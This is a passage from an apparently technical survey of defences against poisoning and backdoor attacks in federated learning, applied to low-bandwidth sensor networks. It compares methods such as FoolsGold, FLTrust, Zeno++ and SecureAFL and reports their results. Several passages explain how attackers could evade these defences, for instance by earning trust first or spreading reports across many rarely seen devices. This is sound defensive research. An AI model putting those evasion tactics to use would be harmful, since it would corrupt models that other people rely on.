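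The guarantee has conditions that a LoRa network would struggle to meet. The server must sample clients uniformly and know an upper limit, below one half, on the malicious share of the fleet. The larger cohort must be big enough for the robust rule to work even if every malicious client is in it. With 240 sensors, 24 of them malicious, and a rule that tolerates 20%, that cohort needs at least 120 sensors, each sending a full gradient. For a model the size of the one in the bridge simulation, that upload takes 14 days at LoRaWAN's standard top rate. Making these rounds rarer weakens the guarantee, as Allouah and colleagues object, because the error due to differences between clients grows in proportion to 1/p. In the other rounds, clients need two successive versions of the model, and a sensor that missed a broadcast does not have both.

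A simpler variant suits such a sensor better. The client sends an ordinary update, and the server clips its distance from the previous combined update, as in centred clipping, but with a limit tied to the model's last step. Malinovsky and colleagues did not prove that this variant works, but in tests on MNIST with heterogeneous data, neither of the two robust rules withstood the shift-back attack without this clipping, and adding it did no harm under other attacks.

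### How many clients an attacker can control

Cohort size would hardly matter if attackers controlled very few clients. If 1% of clients were malicious and each round used a cohort of eight, the chance of attackers making up half or more of a cohort at least once in 1,000 rounds would be 0.07%.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that the real share of malicious clients is lower still. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only corrupts data and 0.01% for one who manipulates updates, whereas studies of untargeted attacks usually assume 20% to 50%. A quarter of the clients of Google's Gboard keyboard would be about 250 million phones. To control that many, an attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each, or rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), and then evade security software and keep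 up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could control that many phones through the app could probably control the server too.

"Back to the Drawing Board" found that when 1% of clients were malicious, they usually reduced accuracy by less than 1% if the server used a robust aggregation rule, and that norm clipping protected as well as more elaborate rules. The paper also calls plain averaging highly robust, which is harder to accept because manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients reduced its accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%.

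The argument that attacks cost too much depends on the size of the fleet. At $25 a device, a quarter of Gboard's phones would cost an attacker over $6 billion, but a tenth of a fleet of 240 sensors would cost $600. In the bridge simulation, a single compromised client would make up 14% of the network. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already stopped fake accounts, and that dropouts affect honest and malicious clients equally. The second assumption fails when honest sensors sleep while the attacker's devices stay awake.

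An attacker who uses fake clients, as in PoisonedFL, doesn't need to hijack devices. Cao and Gong (2022) had already proposed such an attack in *MPAF* and found that it greatly reduced accuracy even against classical defences and norm clipping. Whether an attacker could add one fake client for every five genuine ones, as Xie and colleagues assumed, depends on who can register. Anyone can install a phone app many times, but if the owner of a sensor network enrols every device by hand, the attacker has to take over existing sensors or steal their keys.

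Attackers hijack Internet of Things devices in large numbers. According to ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026), the Kimwolf botnet had infected over two million hosts by January 2026, and Android televisions and streaming devices were among its main targets. Authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada later acted against four botnets, including Kimwolf, that together had infected an estimated three million or more devices. Another botnet, Aisuru, had hijacked home routers and surveillance cameras, and researchers linked it to a record attack that flooded Microsoft's Azure cloud with traffic in October 2025.

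Criminals used the devices in these botnets to overload websites or to disguise the origin of their traffic, and ITPro reports no case of poisoned training. To poison a model, a botnet's operator would need to control clients of the same model and tamper with their data or training program. Still, the botnets show that controlling millions of devices is affordable, and they suggest that infections are spread unevenly, since one flaw can expose every device of the same type. A fleet of identical sensors may therefore have almost no malicious clients one month and a majority the next, and then even a cohort that includes the whole fleet has no honest majority.

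The devices in a botnet also act together, which some defences for the Internet of Things do not account for. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) test their defence for intrusion-detection networks with up to 50% malicious clients, but they assume that these clients do not collude.

### Comparing clients' histories

If the server cannot count on an honest majority in each round, it can use clients' behaviour in earlier rounds, as Karimireddy and colleagues did with momentum. To compare clients' records, the server needs access to each individual update and a way to recognise returning clients. An attacker who can register new clients can abandon a bad record and start again.

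FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), looks for clients whose updates are too similar. It targets sybils, clients that one attacker controls but presents as independent. Because sybils share a goal, their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients with different data.

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
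2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these sums, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It considers only the parameters in the model's last layer that matter most for its predictions.
3. If a client resembles another one that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server lowers the similarity, so as not to punish an honest client for resembling a sybil.
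4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes high ones towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to an honest client. Step 3 lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95 = 0.09. This gives the honest client a weight of 0.91 and each sybil a weight of 0.05, which step 4 changes to 1 and 0. Adding more sybils does not help the attacker. FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, but it does need at least one honest client with data for each class.

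FoolsGold does not catch a lone attacker, because no other client sends similar updates, and its designers recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. Honest sensors can also look like sybils. Two accelerometers on neighbouring cables of a bridge record nearly the same vibrations, and adding up their updates over many rounds removes the random differences between them. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a fixed threshold and rejects any updates with a similarity above 0.8, on the grounds that honest ones are never so close. That may hold for the image data tested, but updates from neighbouring sensors could easily exceed the threshold.

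The main experiments with FoolsGold compared only clients' current updates, not their histories. This version works from the first time a client reports, but sybils can avoid comparison by reporting in different rounds. When FoolsGold uses histories, the server has to store a vector for every client and compare every pair, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises as a limit on scale. For 10,000 clients and a model the size of Galal's, that means storing about 1.1 GB and comparing 50 million pairs, which is a modest load for a server.

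### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a defence of the same name that compares each client with its own past. An honest client's update depends on its data and the current model, so when the model changes a little, the update should change in a predictable way. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) gives the prediction for client k in round t as

predicted uₖ,ₜ = uₖ,ₜ₋₁ + H (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

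Here H is an estimate of how updates change as the model moves. The server computes it from recent rounds using a standard approximation called L-BFGS. A client's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over a window of rounds; *FedSECA* (2024) uses ten. If the scores fall into more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher scores.

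The results with heterogeneous data are poor. In the experiments of *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) states that detection methods also often flag honest clients as malicious. Both papers promote a rival method, but the weakness is plausible, since PoisonedFL's constant push, for instance, should be easy to predict.

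*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) uses much the same prediction in its defence. The server checks clients over a window of rounds. If it finds malicious ones, it marks the whole window as compromised and excludes those clients from all later rounds. If it wrongly flags an honest sensor, that sensor is permanently excluded too.

### Momentum and reputation

Client momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its updates, uses history to reduce random variation instead of to catch anyone. Allouah and colleagues consider it impractical when the server samples few clients from a large fleet, because each client takes part too rarely for its old gradients to be useful. Wan and colleagues try to allow for absences by having the server compute

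mₜ = gₜ + λ^(t − s) mₛ

where gₜ is the new update, s is the last round in which the client took part, and λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.9, history keeps 35% of its weight after ten rounds away and almost none after 100. This prevents an outdated direction from distorting the new update, but a client that returns after a long absence is left with one noisy update. Its random variation is about 4.4 times as large as in the running average of a client that is always present, so a filter is more likely to treat it as an outlier.

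A reputation score records how often a client's updates have passed the server's filter. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, compare each client's model with the combined one in every round and discard those that differ too much from the rest. A client's reputation is

(3 + good updates) / (6 + all updates)

Each client's score starts at one half, and the server multiplies the client's weight in the average by this score. If the server is more than 95% sure that the client's true rate of good updates is at most one half, it blocks the client permanently. The paper says blocking takes at least five bad updates, but by its formula the probability is 94.5% after five and passes 95% only after the sixth. The score does not change while a client is absent.

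In tests with 30% faulty or malicious clients, the method blocked every client that sent random noise, usually after about five rounds. But every client took part in every round until blocked, and the attacks were crude. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that subtler attacks might get through. Wan and colleagues add that attackers can behave well at first to earn trust. The formula lets a client with 100 good updates send about 125 bad ones before the server blocks it. The server still discards each update it recognises as bad, so the danger comes from the bad updates it misses and gives almost full weight. Wan and colleagues therefore also keep a score for the last ten rounds in which a client took part, and select clients by the worse of the two records. A client in the shift-back attack would have excellent scores on both records until the round in which it attacks.

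### A sensor that reports twice a year

Some sensors transmit only when a battery has recharged or a vehicle with a receiver passes. For one that reports twice a year, these methods have the following effects:

| Method | Appearances it needs | Effect on the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | One, though more make the comparison more reliable | Full weight unless another client's updates look similar |
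| FLDetector | Two in successive rounds for a prediction, ten for the full window | No usable prediction, and five years to fill the window |
| *When Clients Are Orchestrated* | At least two within one window | No prediction if the window is shorter than six months |
| Client momentum | About ten | No reduction in random variation |
| Reputation of Muñoz-González and colleagues | Five or six bad updates before a block | Weight near one half if honest; two and a half to three years before a block if malicious |
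| Selection record of Wan and colleagues | Ten rounds at the start with all clients present | A starting phase of about five years |

The server has to decide how to treat a client that it cannot yet judge, unless it estimates the updates the client would have sent between its actual reports. If it trusts newcomers, an attacker can use many devices a few times each. An attacker with 24 compromised sensors that each report twice a year can send 96 updates in two years, and no sensor will have sent the five updates that the server needs to block a client. If the server gives newcomers little weight, it loses data from honest sensors in the most remote places. Selecting clients by reputation makes this worse, because a sensor with a short record is less likely to be chosen on the rare occasions when it is online, so its record stays short.

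### Combining updates at the gateway

A gateway receives messages from its sensors far more often than would be practical for a distant server, so it could do some of the filtering. In *SHFL*, Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024) divide the work between edge servers, which sit close to the devices, and a central server. Each edge server measures how far its devices' models are from the global model, excludes the most distant ones, up to the expected number of attackers, and averages a random selection of the rest. The central server then gives more weight to edge servers whose combined model is close to the global one and which report more data. The method reduced the effect of poisoning on accuracy by up to 31% compared with plain averaging, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

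Like a fixed clipping limit, filtering by distance penalises sensors that train for months between reports. Small groups can also lack an honest majority when malicious sensors are scattered at random. With 100 gateways that each serve eight sensors, and 10% of all sensors malicious, there is a 40% chance that half or more of the sensors are malicious at one or more gateways. Because the sensors stay where they are, the honest sensors at such a gateway lack a majority in every round instead of one round in 200. The central server can probably cope with one or two such gateways among 100, but it would have more difficulty if an attacker had taken over all the sensors in one region.

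Combining updates at the gateway saves data on the link between gateway and server. With 100 sensors and a model of Galal's size, the gateway forwards 114 kB per round instead of 11.4 MB, which over NB-IoT takes under four seconds instead of six minutes. Each sensor must still send its whole update to the gateway, within the same duty cycle, and download the model from it. Standard LoRaWAN gateways forward encrypted messages that they cannot read, so an owner who wants them to combine updates must give them the devices' keys or run the application's server on them.

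The server no longer receives individual updates, so it can apply Krum, FoolsGold or a reputation score only to whole gateways. A gateway's average does not show whether the gateway has dropped honest sensors with unusual data. The gateway can keep records of its own sensors, but a sensor on a vehicle that moves between gateways starts without a record at each new one unless the gateways share their records.

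Tavallaie and colleagues consider only malicious clients and trust the edge servers. A gateway may be easier to attack than a sensor, because it is a small computer with a permanent internet connection. ITPro describes malware called KadNap that had infected over 14,000 such edge devices by March 2026, most of them routers. Whoever controls a gateway can replace the combined update of all its sensors without touching any of them, and can give that update more weight by overstating how much data it represents. In a network of ten gateways with 24 sensors each, one compromised gateway is equivalent to 24 compromised sensors. Krum at the central server would tolerate up to three such gateways out of ten, but if the network has only one gateway, the server has nothing to compare it with. The server could ask for a random sample of the original updates, each signed by its sensor, and check that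 the gateway passes them on unaltered. To check the average itself, the server would need all the original updates, and the gateway would no longer save any traffic.

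## Judging updates that were computed from an old model

Filters that compare updates assume that all clients started from the same model. A sensor that is out of contact for weeks breaks this assumption, because it trains on the last model it received while the server continues to update the global model. By the time the sensor reports, its update may be hundreds of rounds stale.

### Why a late honest update looks malicious

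Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and every honest client has the loss (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. With a step size of 1, a client that trains at w sends the update 1 − w. A client that trained at w = 0 sends +1, which would have moved the model to the minimum at w = 1. By the time this update arrives, the global model has moved to 1.5, and clients that train at 1.5 send −0.5.

The late update (+1) points the opposite way from a current client's update (−0.5) and is twice as long. A malicious client that trained at 1.5, reversed its update and doubled it would also send +1, so the server cannot tell from the number alone which client is honest. If four current clients and one late client report, the median is −0.5 and the late update has no effect. Krum and FLAME would discard it too. If three of the five clients are late, the median is +1, and the server moves the model to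 2.5 although nobody has attacked it.

The filters correctly prevent the server from applying the late update unchanged, which would raise the loss from 0.125 to 1.125. Giving old updates less weight limits the harm but also reduces the influence of the sensors that report least often. A late update can stand out even when it points the right way. For example, if the global model has only reached 0.9, current clients send +0.1 and the late client sends ten times as much.

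Staleness depends on how many updates the server applies while a client is away. In asynchronous training, each update starts a new round. If 240 sensors each report once a month, the server applies 239 other updates between two reports from the same sensor. If 50 sensors normally report every day and one goes offline for three weeks, its next update is about 1,000 rounds old.

### Updates that arrive one at a time

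Asynchronous training also removes the group of updates that a median or Krum needs, because the server must decide whether to apply each update as it arrives. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that collecting a few successive updates does not solve the problem, because the same malicious client may have sent all of them.

An attacker gains influence by reporting more often. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) therefore assumes that less than half of the updates are malicious, rather than limiting the share of malicious clients. Suppose that in a fleet of 240 sensors, the 216 honest ones report monthly and the 24 malicious ones report daily. The attacker controls 10% of the sensors but sends 77% of the updates.

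### Checking whether a client's updates change smoothly

Damaskinos and colleagues introduced Kardam, the earliest of these defences, in 2018. Like FLDetector, it relies on honest updates changing only a little when the model changes only a little. The server compares each update with the previous one from the same client and computes

change in the update / change in the model the client trained on

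It rejects the update if this ratio is unusually high. The server needs no data of its own, but it has to keep a record of which model it sent to each client.

This test works well on stale updates because it uses the model that the client trained on. In the one-parameter example, an honest client's update changes from +1 at w = 0 to −0.5 at w = 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5/1.5 = 1, however late the updates arrive. A malicious client that reverses every update sends −1 and then +0.5, which also gives a ratio of 1. The test catches clients that enlarge their updates or suddenly change their behaviour, but it misses a client that has sent reversed updates of normal length from the start.

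The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) describes two further parts of Kardam. One reduces the weight of stale updates. The other, a frequency filter, keeps malicious clients from crowding out honest ones with long runs of updates. According to the survey, this filter is too harsh for asynchronous training. It would be especially harsh on a sensor that stays silent for a month and then sends several updates while a vehicle with a receiver is nearby.

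In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, Kardam rejected all the malicious updates but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. The server would have got a better model by training on its own small dataset. The test was not quite fair, because four or eight of the ten clients were malicious and Kardam is designed for less than a third. But Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024) stayed within that limit in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, with ten malicious clients among 40, and Kardam still failed. When the malicious clients reversed their updates and made them ten times as long, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%, no better than guessing.

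### Collecting updates in buffers

BASGD, which Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, proposed, gathers enough updates to use a median after all:

1. The server sets up B buffers and assigns each client to one of them.
2. When an update arrives, the server adds it to the average in that client's buffer and sends the client the latest global model.
3. Once every buffer contains at least one update, the server takes the median or trimmed mean of the buffer averages, changes the global model and empties the buffers.
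4. If the buffers take too long to fill, the server empties them anyway and assigns the clients to new ones.

However often a malicious client reports, it affects only its own buffer. To keep a majority of buffers clean, the number of buffers, B, must be at least 2f + 1, where f is the number of malicious clients. With 24 malicious sensors among 240, the server needs 49 buffers of about five sensors each. If each sensor reports once a month at a random time, the server receives eight updates a day but takes about 27 days on average to fill all 49 buffers, so it changes the model only about once a month. A shorter time limit makes matters worse, because the server then discards updates that sensors have spent hours transmitting.

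The buffers also mix updates computed from different versions of the model. A buffer whose only update is three weeks old can look as abnormal as one that contains an attack, so the median excludes it.

### FLTrust's clean reference data

If updates can't be compared with one another, the server can compare them with an update of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced this approach for synchronous training. In each round, the server obtains a reference update r by training on a clean reference dataset, usually of 100 examples. It then combines the clients' updates uᵢ in three steps:

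1. It measures the angle θᵢ between each uᵢ and r, and gives the client the trust score sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ).
2. It rescales every update to the length of r.
3. It takes the average, weighted by the trust scores:

combined update = Σᵢ sᵢ (‖r‖/‖uᵢ‖) uᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Suppose r is (2, 0) and three clients send (1, 0), (3, 3) and (−20, 5). Their trust scores are 1, 0.71 and 0, so the third update has no influence, regardless of its length. Rescaling the other two to the length of r gives (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41), and their average, weighted by trust score, is (1.76, 0.59).

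Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. Under untargeted attacks, including one designed against FLTrust itself, the test error was at most four percentage points higher than with plain averaging and no attack. The backdoor success rate never exceeded 3%. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, and on some datasets it withstood the attack designed against it with 60% malicious clients.

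These results depend on good reference data, which the service provider has to collect. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which has employees type on its Gboard keyboard. To test what happens when the reference data is unbalanced, they drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The next table gives the test errors under the attack designed against FLTrust, for CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of human activities recorded by phone sensors.

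| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | Activities, no attack | Activities, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 18% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% | 6% | 9% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 7% | 48% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 48% | 48% |

Moderately unbalanced data does little harm until someone attacks. An owner who tests the system only without attacks would therefore miss the weakness. When 80% of the examples come from one class, CIFAR-10 training fails even without an attack.

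In a sensor network, the reference data is more likely to lack a class. In the earlier example of seven sensors that each record a different fault, suppose the server has examples of only six faults. Its reference update is 1 for each of those six parameters and 0 for the seventh. The six sensors with known faults each get a trust score of 1/√6, or 0.41. The seventh sensor's update is at right angles to the reference, so its score is 0 and the model never learns about its fault. The owner could add examples of that fault to the reference data, but only after discovering it some other way.

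### Zeno++ and AFLGuard

FLTrust's weights have no effect when updates arrive one at a time. With one client, the trust score is in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels out. FLTrust then only rejects the update if it points more than 90 degrees away from the reference, and otherwise rescales and applies it.

Zeno++ uses almost the same test but derives it differently. An update is useful if it lowers the loss on the server's reference data, so the ideal score is

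loss before the update − loss after it − a penalty for its length

Computing this for each arrival takes a lot of work, so Zeno++ approximates it. The server rescales the client's update u to the length of its own reference update r, and accepts it if

γ (r · u) − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γε

where γ is the step size, and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. Because u and r now have the same length, this simplifies to

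cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖r‖²

In the main experiments, the right-hand side was 0.02 − 0.1/‖r‖². The server therefore accepts updates up to roughly a right angle from the reference, and slightly beyond it when r is short. To reduce computation, the server recomputes r only every ten rounds.

The test does not use an update's age. In the one-parameter example, the reference at w = 1.5 is negative, so the server rejects the late +1, which would have increased the loss. Zeno++ therefore needs no limit on staleness to protect the model. It also needs no limit on the number of malicious clients, and it made reasonable progress on CIFAR-10 when eight of the ten clients sent reversed updates ten times the normal length.

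Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest updates. Delays in those experiments were at most 15 rounds, and the researchers had divided the images among the clients at random, so the honest clients held similar data. The server would probably reject even more honest updates if they were older and the data differed more between clients. A client that needs 4.6 hours to upload a model the size of Galal's wastes that radio time whenever the server rejects its update.

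Xie, Koyejo and Gupta suggest that a trusted third party could supply the reference data, or that a group of trusted clients could upload some of their own data with noise added to protect privacy. Their experiments gave the server 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their proof assumes that this data is close to the clients' data. Yang and Li object that keeping training data on the server increases the risk of privacy leaks and may be illegal. This objection matters for messages typed on a phone, but much less for vibration readings from a bridge, where the main difficulty is getting labelled examples of rare faults.

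*AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also compares each arriving update with one that the server computes from trusted data. In the paper's experiments, it was robust against both existing attacks and attacks adapted to it, and did better than earlier asynchronous defences. Like FLTrust and Zeno++, it needs someone to supply data that resembles the clients' data.

AsyncDefender (2025) needs no clean data because it compares the direction of each update with the global model itself. According to *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can exploit this by aligning malicious updates with the global model.

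### Comparing late updates with others of the same age

Cox and colleagues propose Catalyst, a defence that needs no clean data. The server judges a late update by comparing it with updates that other clients computed from the same old model. In the one-parameter example, the late +1 no longer looks wrong, because the other clients that trained at w = 0 also sent +1.

1. The server waits until 2f + 1 clients have sent updates based on the latest model. It filters them with FLAME's clustering and clipping and computes the next model.
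2. When a late update arrives, the server stores it with the earlier updates for the same old model, and sends the client the latest model.
3. Before the next change to the model, the server repeats the clustering for each old model with the late updates included. It applies the late updates that pass, but with a weight that shrinks in proportion to their age.
4. It ignores updates based on models older than the last K versions. In the experiments, K was 5.

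The next table gives percentage accuracies after a fixed training time. In the attack, ten of the 40 clients reversed the direction of their updates and made them ten times as large.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.1 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| Kardam | 92.0 | 36.0 | 64.8 | 10.1 |
| BASGD | 66.9 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 39.3 |
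| Catalyst | 89.4 | 92.0 | 64.6 | 68.7 |

Catalyst did better under attack than without one, as did BASGD on MNIST, probably because the researchers configured both defences according to f, which was 0 without an attack. BASGD then had only one buffer, and Catalyst combined as few as two updates at a time. Against a backdoor attack on MNIST, Catalyst reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%, compared with 12.7% for Kardam and 34.4% for BASGD.

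The slow clients in these experiments were not much slower than average. Training times had a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so about 95% of clients took between 60 and 140 seconds. In a network of 240 sensors that each connect once a month, 24 of them malicious, Catalyst has to wait for 49 updates based on the latest model. About eight sensors a day collect that model, and each returns its update when it next connects, a month later. The server therefore needs about 36 days to get its 49 updates, which allows only ten new models a year. Because new models are so infrequent, hardly any sensor falls more than a version or two behind, and a K of 5 is enough.

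### Estimating what absent clients would have sent

In SecureAFL, which Gao and colleagues presented in June 2026, when one client reports, the server estimates what all the others would have sent and then takes a median. This method doesn't need clean data or a waiting period.

The server first applies a smoothness test like Kardam's. If client i trained on model w and sent u, and had previously trained on w′ and sent u′, its Lipschitz factor is

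λ = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖w − w′‖

The server accepts the update if λ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the factors it has recorded so far. It then estimates the current update of every other client k from that client's last report, which was based on the model wᵥ from round v:

estimated uₖ,ₜ = uₖ,ᵥ + H (wₜ − wᵥ)

H is the same kind of L-BFGS estimate as in FLDetector. Finally, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the new update and all the estimates. If it has rejected the new update, it uses the estimates alone.

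In the one-parameter example, updates fall by 1 when w rises by 1, so H is −1. From the old report of +1 at w = 0, the server estimates an update of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at the current model, which is exactly right. SecureAFL can therefore adjust an old report before applying it.

Estimation also deals with attackers who report too often, because every client has one value in every median, whether it reports hourly or twice a year. In the fleet where malicious sensors sent 77% of the updates, they would supply only 10% of the values. The convergence proof requires fewer than (n − 1)/2 of the n clients to be malicious, which is just under half, and this limit now applies to the whole fleet instead of only the clients that are online.

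If the factors do not change much over time, the server rejects about a fifth of the updates even when all clients are honest, because about 20% of the factors lie above the 80th percentile. A client is probably more likely to pass the filter after a long absence, because the model has moved further and the denominator is larger. This helps honest sensors, but it also lets a malicious one make a bigger change in its update and still pass.

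The estimates are rough, partly because H is not constant for neural networks. If the loss is (w − 1)⁴/4 instead of (w − 1)²/2, the update at w = 0 is still +1, but its rate of change there is −3. The server would then estimate an update of −3.5 at w = 1.5, where the true update is −0.125. Mistakes can also build up, because while a client is absent, the server bases H on its own earlier estimates for that client. When Gao and colleagues compared estimated with true updates on FashionMNIST, the error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and still 59% at the end.

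In a network of 50 clients, 49 of the 50 values in each median are such estimates. They work partly because the median ignores extreme values and partly because new reports keep correcting them. Using only estimates, without the update that had just arrived, raised the error on FashionMNIST from 12% to 41% when there was no attack. The other components mattered mainly under attack. Under the Min-Max attack, the error was 15% for the full method, 35% with an average instead of the median, 87% without the estimates and 90% without the filter.

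Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences between clients' data and devices undermine defences that rely on similarity between models or on consistency over time. SecureAFL's filter relies on consistency over time. If a bridge sensor's data changes abruptly for a legitimate reason, such as a cable starting to fail, its update would change far more than the model's movement explains, and the filter could reject the report that the owner most needs.

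SecureAFL is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. Gao and colleagues suggest doing so for privacy, but the server can't estimate a client's next update if it has only received sums of clients' updates.

### SecureAFL's experiments

The experiments used five datasets. Four were for image classification: FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds). For the fifth, Udacity, the model predicted a car's steering angle from camera images. There were 50 clients for the first three datasets and ten for the other two. A fifth of the clients were malicious and attacked from the first round.

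Five of the ten attacks were untargeted: swapped labels, reversed updates, random noise, Min-Max, and an adaptive attack designed against SecureAFL. The other five planted backdoors. One enlarged the malicious updates, one divided the trigger among several clients, and one kept the malicious model close to the global model. The last two were Neurotoxin, which uses parameters that honest training rarely changes, and 3DFed, which adds disguises such as decoy models.

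The seven methods compared were asynchronous training without a defence, Kardam, BASGD, Zeno++, AFLGuard, AsyncDefender and Sageflow, which groups updates by staleness and checks them on trusted data. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the first four columns of figures are test errors, and the last is the highest success rate among the five backdoors.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Min-Max | Adaptive | Backdoor success |
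|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 82% | 87% | 100% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 83% | 85% | 81% | 100% |
| AsyncDefender | 26% | 49% | 55% | 66% | 44% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 54% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 10% |

SecureAFL's clearest advantage is against backdoors. Against untargeted attacks, Zeno++ performs almost as well, and slightly better under the adaptive attack, although that attack was designed against SecureAFL, not Zeno++.

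The next table shows SecureAFL's results on all five datasets. For Udacity, the figures are root mean squared errors in the predicted steering angle, and the researchers tested no backdoors.

| Dataset | No attack | Worst untargeted attack | Same measure, no defence | Worst backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 12% | 18% | 90% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 35% | 86% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 56% | 95% | 9% |
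| Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 66% | 98% | 3% |
| Udacity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.10 | not tested |

On FashionMNIST, SecureAFL kept the lowest errors of the methods compared when the share of malicious clients rose to 40%, and its error hardly changed as the number of clients grew from 50 to 300.

The methods that need trusted data received 100 clean examples, drawn at random from the clients' own data. Using the clients' data favours these methods, but 100 examples are few. A random sample of this size is likely to miss more than a third of CIFAR-100's classes and about 60% of Tiny-ImageNet's. AFLGuard's error on CIFAR-100 rose to 92% under Min-Max. Yet on Tiny-ImageNet, both AFLGuard and Zeno++ did nearly as well as SecureAFL, so missing classes can't fully explain AFLGuard's high error on CIFAR-100. On FashionMNIST, making the clients' data more heterogeneous sharply raised the errors of AFLGuard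 and Zeno++, even under simple attacks, while SecureAFL's stayed low.

### Delays of ten rounds and absences of weeks

To simulate staleness, the researchers picked a client at random in each round and gave it a global model from one of the last ten rounds, so the average delay was five rounds. In a separate test on FashionMNIST, they varied the maximum delay from 5 to 50 rounds. SecureAFL's error stayed low throughout, while Kardam's rose steeply under random noise once the maximum exceeded 20.

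These delays are short even for the simulated network. In SecureAFL's protocol, a client trains on the model it received after its previous report. With 50 clients picked at random, an average of 49 other updates arrive before a given client's next turn. The main experiments used a tenth of this delay, and the longest setting averaged only 25 rounds. The delay averages 239 rounds in the network of 240 sensors that report monthly, and is about 1,000 rounds for the sensor that misses three weeks while the others report daily.

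The convergence guarantee also weakens quickly with delay. Its error bound contains the term

L² η² τ² G²

where L limits how fast gradients change, η is the server's step size, τ is the longest delay and G limits the size of updates. If τ rises from 10 to 1,000, the term grows by a factor of 10,000. The server can cancel this out by making its steps a hundred times smaller, but training then takes far more rounds. The bound has a separate term for the error of the estimates, which long absences would probably increase too.

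SecureAFL also relies on many reports from each client. Training on FashionMNIST took 20,000 rounds, so each of the 50 clients reported about 400 times. A sensor that reports monthly would need 33 years to send that many reports. Even a sensor that was never offline would need just over a year to upload the 140,000-parameter network 400 times at LoRaWAN's standard top rate and a 1% duty cycle.

### A new download after every report

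In asynchronous training, a client does not have to wait for others, but it still has to download the model. In SecureAFL's basic protocol, the server sends the client a fresh copy of the global model after every update, even one it rejected. BASGD does the same, and Catalyst sends late clients the latest model.

Sending clients different versions of the model at different times can take more airtime on a shared radio channel than synchronous training, because a single broadcast can't serve them all. The default Class B allowance of 79 kB an hour is enough to send Galal's model about 17 times a day. At that rate, each sensor in a fleet of 240 could receive only one download a fortnight, even if no frames were lost. Sending all the trained parameters of the model in the bridge simulation to one sensor takes more than four days, so each of the seven sensors could receive a new copy only about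 once a month.

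## Asking clients to download and check the global model

A server that has no trusted data can ask clients to judge a new global model. The clients' combined private data covers far more situations than any test set the server could collect, and an attacker cannot see it. If a round's updates have planted a backdoor, the new model may make unusual mistakes on some clients' data, and those clients can vote against it. Voting works with secure aggregation, but each voter must first download the model, and in some schemes many earlier models too.

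In an early version of this approach, *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019), selected clients measured the accuracy of models on their own data, and the server used their results to weight the updates. Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of a backdoor, so *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) compares the errors for each class separately.

### How BaFFLe works

1. The server combines the round's updates into a candidate model. It sends this to ten randomly chosen clients, the validators, together with the last 20 or so models that it accepted.
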